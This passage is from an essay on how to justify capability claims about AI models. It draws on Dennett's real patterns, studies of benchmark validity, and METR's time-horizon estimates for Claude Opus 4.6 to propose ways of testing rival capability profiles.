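At the training hospital, the two descriptions do equally well. Testing even a million patches there would measure accuracy more precisely but give no evidence about which description is right. At a new hospital, the descriptions usually differ by hundreds of bits. If accuracy there is about 78%, neither description is much good, and the evaluator needs one in between.

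D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, explain why such ties are common. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the same source. These models may behave very differently in use. They found evidence of this in medical imaging, language processing and every other application they examined, even when the models differed only in their random seeds. A developer who chooses a model by its held-out score can't tell from that score how it will behave in use.

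*Accuracy on the Line* found that same-source scores predict performance elsewhere very well on some other datasets. Among 1,060 classifiers trained on one collection of photographs, accuracy on the original collection predicted accuracy on a newly assembled one with an R² of 0.997, where 1 is a perfect fit. The relationship was nearly as strong for satellite images from later years. But researchers could discover this only by testing the models on the new images, and the tumour data show that the relationship can't be taken for granted.

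Claims about coding skill face the same problem, because a model may fix unseen bugs in familiar projects only because it has learned patterns specific to those projects. The models that Shibaev and colleagues tested seem closer to the narrow case, since training that greatly raised their SWE-bench scores did little for other kinds of coding. Pizzochero and Ratti note that the training data for many widely used models are not public. Without those data, an outside evaluator may be unable to tell whether a new test is more like the unseen slides from RUMC or the slides from CWZ.

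## What evaluators should test and report, and what to do when they disagree

Two evaluators can test the same model carefully and still describe it differently. In Dennett's example, the gamblers Brown and Jones predict Ella's behaviour equally well overall, but Brown expects her to kill herself and Jones does not.

### Two profiles of one model

Suppose Brown and Jones now evaluate an AI model for a hospital. Each writes a capability profile, a short account of what the model does well and badly. Brown writes that the model is good at database work but bad at following vague instructions. Jones writes that it is good at short jobs but bad at long ones. They predict the results of 1,000 programming jobs. As with Ella, they disagree about 60 of them and are right equally often. The hospital then asks whether the model can move its patient records to a new database. The instructions are precise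 but the job is long, so Brown predicts success and Jones predicts failure.

Dennett expected the reply that such a tie can't last, because one account will eventually do better on new cases or turn out to follow from a wider theory. He granted that this may often happen but denied that it must. If there is no pattern in who wins the disputed bets, there may be no deeper fact that makes one account the true one.

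A closer look at Ella would not show that Brown understood her beliefs better. In the last seconds before she acted, the evidence would come to favour Brown, and enough detail about her brain might have revealed the outcome much earlier. Dennett accepts this, but replies that anyone who uses such details is predicting from physical states rather than beliefs. Brown didn't have those details either. Similarly, a record of the model's calculations might reveal that it was about to lose the hospital's data. That would help anyone who could stop the job, but it would not show that Jones was right to blame the job's length.

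A realist would say that Brown and Jones gave up too soon. Perhaps the model loses track of its earlier steps, and researchers who found the cause could say which profile was right. Millière made a similar argument about grammar. The argument is stronger for AI models than for people, because researchers can change a model's internal state and run it again. But they might find a mechanism for database work that becomes unreliable after many steps, in which case Brown and Jones would both be partly right.

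Evaluators also have an easier option, because a model can attempt the same job many times, whereas Ella decides only once. The hospital could fill a copy of its database with invented patients and run the model on it a hundred times. Brown and Jones could also look for other jobs on which their profiles disagree. Only 6% of ordinary jobs meet that condition, so choosing them deliberately would let Brown and Jones get 100 useful jobs without running about 1,700. If Brown then wins 65 of the 100, luck is an unlikely explanation, since two equally good predictors would produce a result that favourable to Brown less than once in 500 times. A permanent tie is therefore less likely with a model than with Ella, though it could still happen if testers can't reproduce an important condition, such as staff editing the records while the model moves them.

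### What the cost of error can settle

The hospital may have to decide before anyone has run these tests. Dennett lists the danger of errors among the reasons for choosing one pattern over another, along with the speed and effort of using it. Suppose that a success would save the hospital $2,000 and a failure would cost it $50,000. Using the model pays on average only if its chance of success is above

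50,000 / (50,000 + 2,000) = 96.2%.

Brown's profile puts the chance of success at 99%, and Jones's puts it at 60%. The hospital would have to be about 93% sure that Brown was right before going ahead, but the two records are equal, so it has no reason to be that sure. It should therefore use Jones's profile for planning. If a backup would reduce the cost of failure to $1,000, the model would need only a 33% chance of success, and the hospital could go ahead whichever profile it used.

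None of this makes Jones's profile truer. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) separate the two questions because people can interpret a score correctly and still lack good grounds for acting on it. They want a decision rule to weigh benefits against drawbacks, treat different groups fairly and avoid harming the wider system. They add that how much evidence people should demand before accepting a scientific claim also depends on how bad it would be to be wrong, a problem philosophers call inductive risk.

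### What the designers of 445 benchmarks reported

Few published evaluations compare two profiles. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences for new benchmarks of language models. GPT-4o mini screened the papers first, and 29 experts then selected and examined 445 benchmarks.

| What the designers did | Share of benchmarks |
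|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measured it | 53.4% |
| Compared it with benchmarks of similar things | 35.2% |
| Compared it with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined range | 17.1% |
| Reported uncertainty or used a statistical test | 16.0% |

Nearly half of the definitions were contested. The percentages are approximate because two experts examining the same paper agreed only moderately (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). The review also stops at 2024 and leaves out benchmarks that companies released without submitting them to these conferences.

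Bean and colleagues make eight recommendations. Benchmark designers should define what they are measuring, stop other skills from affecting the score, choose representative tasks and explain any reuse of old data. They should also check whether models have already seen the tasks, compare models statistically, analyse the errors and justify the claim that their benchmark measures what it is supposed to.

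Someone who holds the real-patterns view would ask for much of this. Checking for leaked tasks tests the rival description that a model has memorised the answers, and analysing errors means reading the list of exceptions. The advice on representative tasks is about projectibility. In one of the review's examples, an exam without calculators uses numbers that keep the arithmetic easy, so success on it would not predict success with larger numbers.

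Bean and colleagues' recommendations are stricter about definitions than the real-patterns view is. A pattern can be real before anyone has defined it, and in a thesis, Kearns found several capabilities in a leaderboard before naming them. Bean and colleagues also want every sub-component measured separately, whereas on the real-patterns view, splitting a capability is worthwhile only if it improves the description. But evaluators could follow all eight recommendations without forecasting results on another kind of task or checking whether a general ranking of models would have predicted the scores just as well.

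Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did a check of this kind in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. For each suitable pair of benchmarks, they hid a fifth of the results and predicted them in two ways. One method gave each model a single ability score for both benchmarks, and the other gave it a separate score for each. If the benchmarks measure different things, separate scores should predict better.

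Separate scores raised the AUC by only 0.011 for pairs with one knowledge benchmark and one reasoning benchmark, less than the 0.016 gain for pairs in which both benchmarks were meant to measure reasoning. These data therefore give no reason to describe knowledge and reasoning as two capabilities. The gain was much larger, 0.062, for pairs with one test of refusal, where a model should decline harmful requests, and one of over-refusal, where it should not decline harmless ones. However, the hidden results came from the same benchmarks as the rest, so the experiment can't show whether knowledge and reasoning would separate on new kinds of task.

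Desai and colleagues also found that a benchmark's name can be a poor guide to its results. Benchmarks that use a language model to mark free-text answers ranked models similarly, and sharing this marking method predicted agreement better than sharing a subject did. One item in BBQ, a benchmark of social bias, says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell, but a model might answer "John" because of a stereotype or because it reasons badly. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. Companies often report BBQ as their only measure of bias, so readers may mistake better reasoning for less bias.

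### A web of constructs or a chain of inferences

Freiesleben thinks designers go wrong before they write any tasks. To claim that a model reasons well, they should start with a nomological network, a web of stated links between constructs and observations. According to the psychologists Cronbach and Meehl, who introduced the idea in 1955, "reasoning" gets its meaning from its place in the web, much as a chess piece gets its role from the rules.

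For human reasoning, psychologists already have such a network in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. It has narrow tasks at the bottom, such as continuing a number sequence, broad capabilities in the middle, including reasoning and working memory, and a general factor at the top. Designers would write a benchmark for each task, combine the results into a reasoning score, and check that score against the network. In Freiesleben's example, reasoning should correlate with working memory but not with emotional intelligence.

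If a model scored very high on reasoning and very low on working memory, either the benchmarks or the network could be wrong. No rule determines which is wrong, but Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first because AI researchers are still learning to design them. The network could also be wrong for AI, since it is a theory of human minds. Freiesleben would still start with this network, because people who hear that a model can "reason" will expect of it what they expect of a person who reasons well.

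The inferential account, which Messick proposed and Kane refined, starts from what someone wants to conclude. Suppose a company wants to infer from a reasoning score that a model can fill in tax forms. The company needs evidence for each step from the score to that conclusion, and it has to consider the consequences of acting on the conclusion. Unlike Borsboom's account, the inferential account doesn't require the company to show that reasoning exists inside the model and causes the score. Freiesleben objects that the inferential account offers little help in working out what reasoning is, so designers can't tell whether their tasks have left out an important part of it. But the two accounts are compatible, and Freiesleben expects the inferential one to become more useful as attention turns to the legal and ethical uses of scores.

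Freiesleben and Zezulka develop the inferential account for machine learning. They write its basic form as

M(F) ∧ A → I,

which means that the measured scores of a set of models F, together with assumptions A, support an inference I. Evaluators state the inference, list the assumptions, gather evidence for and against them, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. Longer inferences need more assumptions.

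| Inference | What the evaluator concludes | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalization | The model will do as well on new items from the same source. | The items are independent of the model, drawn in the same way, and numerous enough. |
| Extrapolation | It will do as well on other relevant benchmarks. | Scores stay stable across related data, and one measure of success is informative about others. |
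| Conceptualization | It will do as well on the task in general. | The items and the scoring represent that task. |
| Predictability | No model could do much better. | Researchers tried varied models, had enough data and measured the relevant facts. |
| Decision | Someone should act on the result. | The rule for acting reflects costs, is fair and does no wider harm. |

Their main example is ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When researchers assembled a new set in the same way, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but their ranking hardly changed. This is evidence that models that do better on ImageNet are usually better at classifying images, but it doesn't support assuming that a model will have the same error rate on other images.

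In another example, 160 teams tried to predict six outcomes in the lives of 15-year-olds, such as school grades. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing the average, the best score for any outcome was 0.23. Lives may be more predictable than these scores suggest, because the data covered only 4,242 families, and later interviews turned up relevant facts that the survey had missed, such as one child's strong support from people outside the immediate family. As with Dennett's frames, failing to find a short description does not prove that none exists.

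The nomological account is close to the real-patterns view. Both allow a capability claim to be true without a matching inner part, and both count it against the claim if the expected relations fail to appear. Freiesleben also requires someone to propose the neighbouring constructs in advance. This is reasonable when the evaluator uses an everyday word. A score that predicted many results but had no connection with memory or planning might describe a real pattern, though "reasoning" would be a misleading name for it.

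Checking a network is also less demanding than Dennett's test in one respect, because correlations can match the network without favouring it over a simpler description. Most of the capability benchmarks that Desai and colleagues tested correlate with one another, so a correlation between reasoning and working memory would be weak evidence for any particular theory. A prediction that two capabilities don't correlate would be a harder test. The conditions in Freiesleben and Zezulka also fail to rule out a simpler description, since scores can carry over to new benchmarks even if a general ranking predicts them equally well. But their conditions on fairness and wider harm go beyond Dennett's test, because they concern how people use a pattern rather than whether it exists.

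### A procedure and a twelve-hour claim

An evaluator who wants to claim a capability on the real-patterns view could proceed as follows.

1. Say which results are the data.
2. Name a simple baseline and at least one serious rival description.
3. Write down what each description predicts for a new kind of task, and then run the test.
4. Report the exceptions and look for a pattern in them.
5. State the range of tasks and conditions over which the claim has held.

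In March 2026, for example, METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% time horizon of 11 hours and 59 minutes (METR, 2026). This means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that would take a skilled person 12 hours, not that it can work alone for 12 hours.

The data are passes and failures on about 230 tasks from about 80 families of similar tasks. The shortest take a person one second and the longest more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task eight times. METR describes its chance of success as

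p = σ(β(log h − log t)),

where σ is the logistic function (an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1), t is the time a person needs, h is the 50% time horizon and β controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. With h at 12 hours and β at 0.6, the chance of success reaches 80% only for tasks of about 1.2 hours, which is roughly what METR found for Opus 4.6. Extending the same curve to 98% gives tasks of about one minute. In a separate note on the limits of the measure, METR (2026) points out that some jobs are worth automating only at 98% or more, and that the data can't support estimates at 99%.

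The simplest baseline would be the model's overall pass rate, ignoring task length. METR used other curves as rival descriptions and compared them all by leaving out one family of tasks at a time and predicting the results on it. The formula above, with one value of β for all models, predicted best. Giving each model its own β fit the known results more closely but predicted the missing ones less well. Reasonable alternatives reduced the 12-hour estimate by up to 35%, to just under 8 hours.

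All these rivals are based on the assumption that length makes a task hard, but the exceptions suggest that something else matters too. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, a model that tried each task six times would have all passes or all failures on only about 3% of tasks. The tasks must therefore differ in some way other than length, and a description that identified the difference could predict success much better.

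A few tasks also strongly affect the result for Opus 4.6. When METR left out the 15% of tasks that are public, the horizon fell from about 12 hours to 7 hours and 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from RE-Bench, a set of five public tasks in AI research. The model might have seen solutions to these tasks, or it might be unusually good at optimisation, which they require. Anthropic told METR it had not trained the model on any of the public tasks, and the model does well on similar problems elsewhere. METR suspects the drop mainly shows how much a handful of tasks can affect the result.

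Evaluators could test this with a forecast. If Opus 4.6 is good at optimisation, it should do about as well on new, private optimisation tasks as on RE-Bench, but if it had seen the solutions, it should do worse. Leaving out a family of tasks is a weaker test, because the other families come from the same collection. Results on new benchmarks can be forecast, at least for some tasks. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) rated what tasks demand and what 15 language models can do, and used the ratings to predict individual results. The predictions were better than those of opaque statistical predictors, especially for new tasks and new benchmarks.

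Failures on very easy tasks are another kind of exception. METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. This improved the model's record, but its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The failures on easy tasks had made the fitted curve fall gently, and without them it fell more steeply. A reader who saw only the two horizons would think the model had got worse.

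As for range, the tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are self-contained and can be marked by a computer. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks and when people judged the work as a whole. For visual computer use, METR reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter. If that ratio held for Opus 4.6, its 12-hour horizon would shrink to between 7 and 18 minutes. The claim also has an upper limit, because no task is longer than 30 hours, and in May 2026 METR began to warn that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

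A fuller version of the claim would be that Opus 4.6 succeeds about half the time on self-contained technical tasks that take a skilled newcomer roughly 7 to 12 hours, depending on the choice of tasks and curve. For 80% success, the limit is one to two hours. The choice of tasks alone can change such estimates by a factor of two in either direction. This version would be less memorable than "12 hours" but much more useful to someone deciding which jobs to give the model. METR had already published nearly everything needed to write it.

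### Would an instrumentalist do anything differently?

An instrumentalist could follow all five steps, because people who think "coding ability" refers to nothing still want good predictions. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 NeurIPS keynote, recommends much of the same practice without relying on any view about whether capabilities are real. One of its examples is Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oscar Pfungst showed that Hans was reading facial expressions, since the horse failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or when it couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst didn't need a theory of real patterns to find cases where two descriptions of the horse predicted different results, which is what Brown and Jones should do.

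The objection is mostly right. The procedure would change more for realists, who might otherwise wait until an internal component is found before accepting a capability, and for operationalists, who see no need for a rival description of what a score measures.

Philosophical assumptions influence how some researchers read results. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) describes how realists and pluralists about intelligence draw opposite conclusions from the same benchmarks. Pluralists doubt that people and language models develop the same capabilities. When scores jump as models get larger, realists see a new capability and pluralists see an effect of the scoring. Suppose a task has ten steps and a model's success rate on each step rises from 80% to 95%. Its chance of getting all ten right rises from 11% to 60%. The success rate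 on the whole task jumps, but the success rate on each step does not. A user who needs all ten steps to be right has good reason to care about the jump. Someone who specifies which data they are describing can accept all of this, though a careful instrumentalist could too.

Instrumentalists and defenders of real patterns differ when a prediction works but nobody can summarise it. Suppose someone trains a huge network to read a task and predict whether a model will pass, and its predictions are more accurate than those from any short profile of the model. An instrumentalist would have the predictions they wanted and could stop using capability terms. A defender of real patterns would use the network too, but would not treat its success as evidence that the model has "reasoning ability". That success doesn't show that a short description of the model exists, and the defender still has a reason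 to look for one.

The position also gives evaluators a stronger reason than instrumentalism does to publish every result. If patterns exist in the data whether or not anyone has a use for them, someone else may find one that the original evaluator missed. Desai and colleagues released their results item by item, and METR publishes its raw data. An instrumentalist might do the same out of courtesy or to help with future predictions, but on that view there is nothing else to report once a summary has served its purpose.

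The two views also differ when Brown's and Jones's profiles still predict equally well after every test. An instrumentalist can keep the more convenient profile and discard the other. On Dennett's view, both patterns are real, so an evaluator who reports only Brown's profile leaves out true information about the model, including Jones's warning about long jobs.
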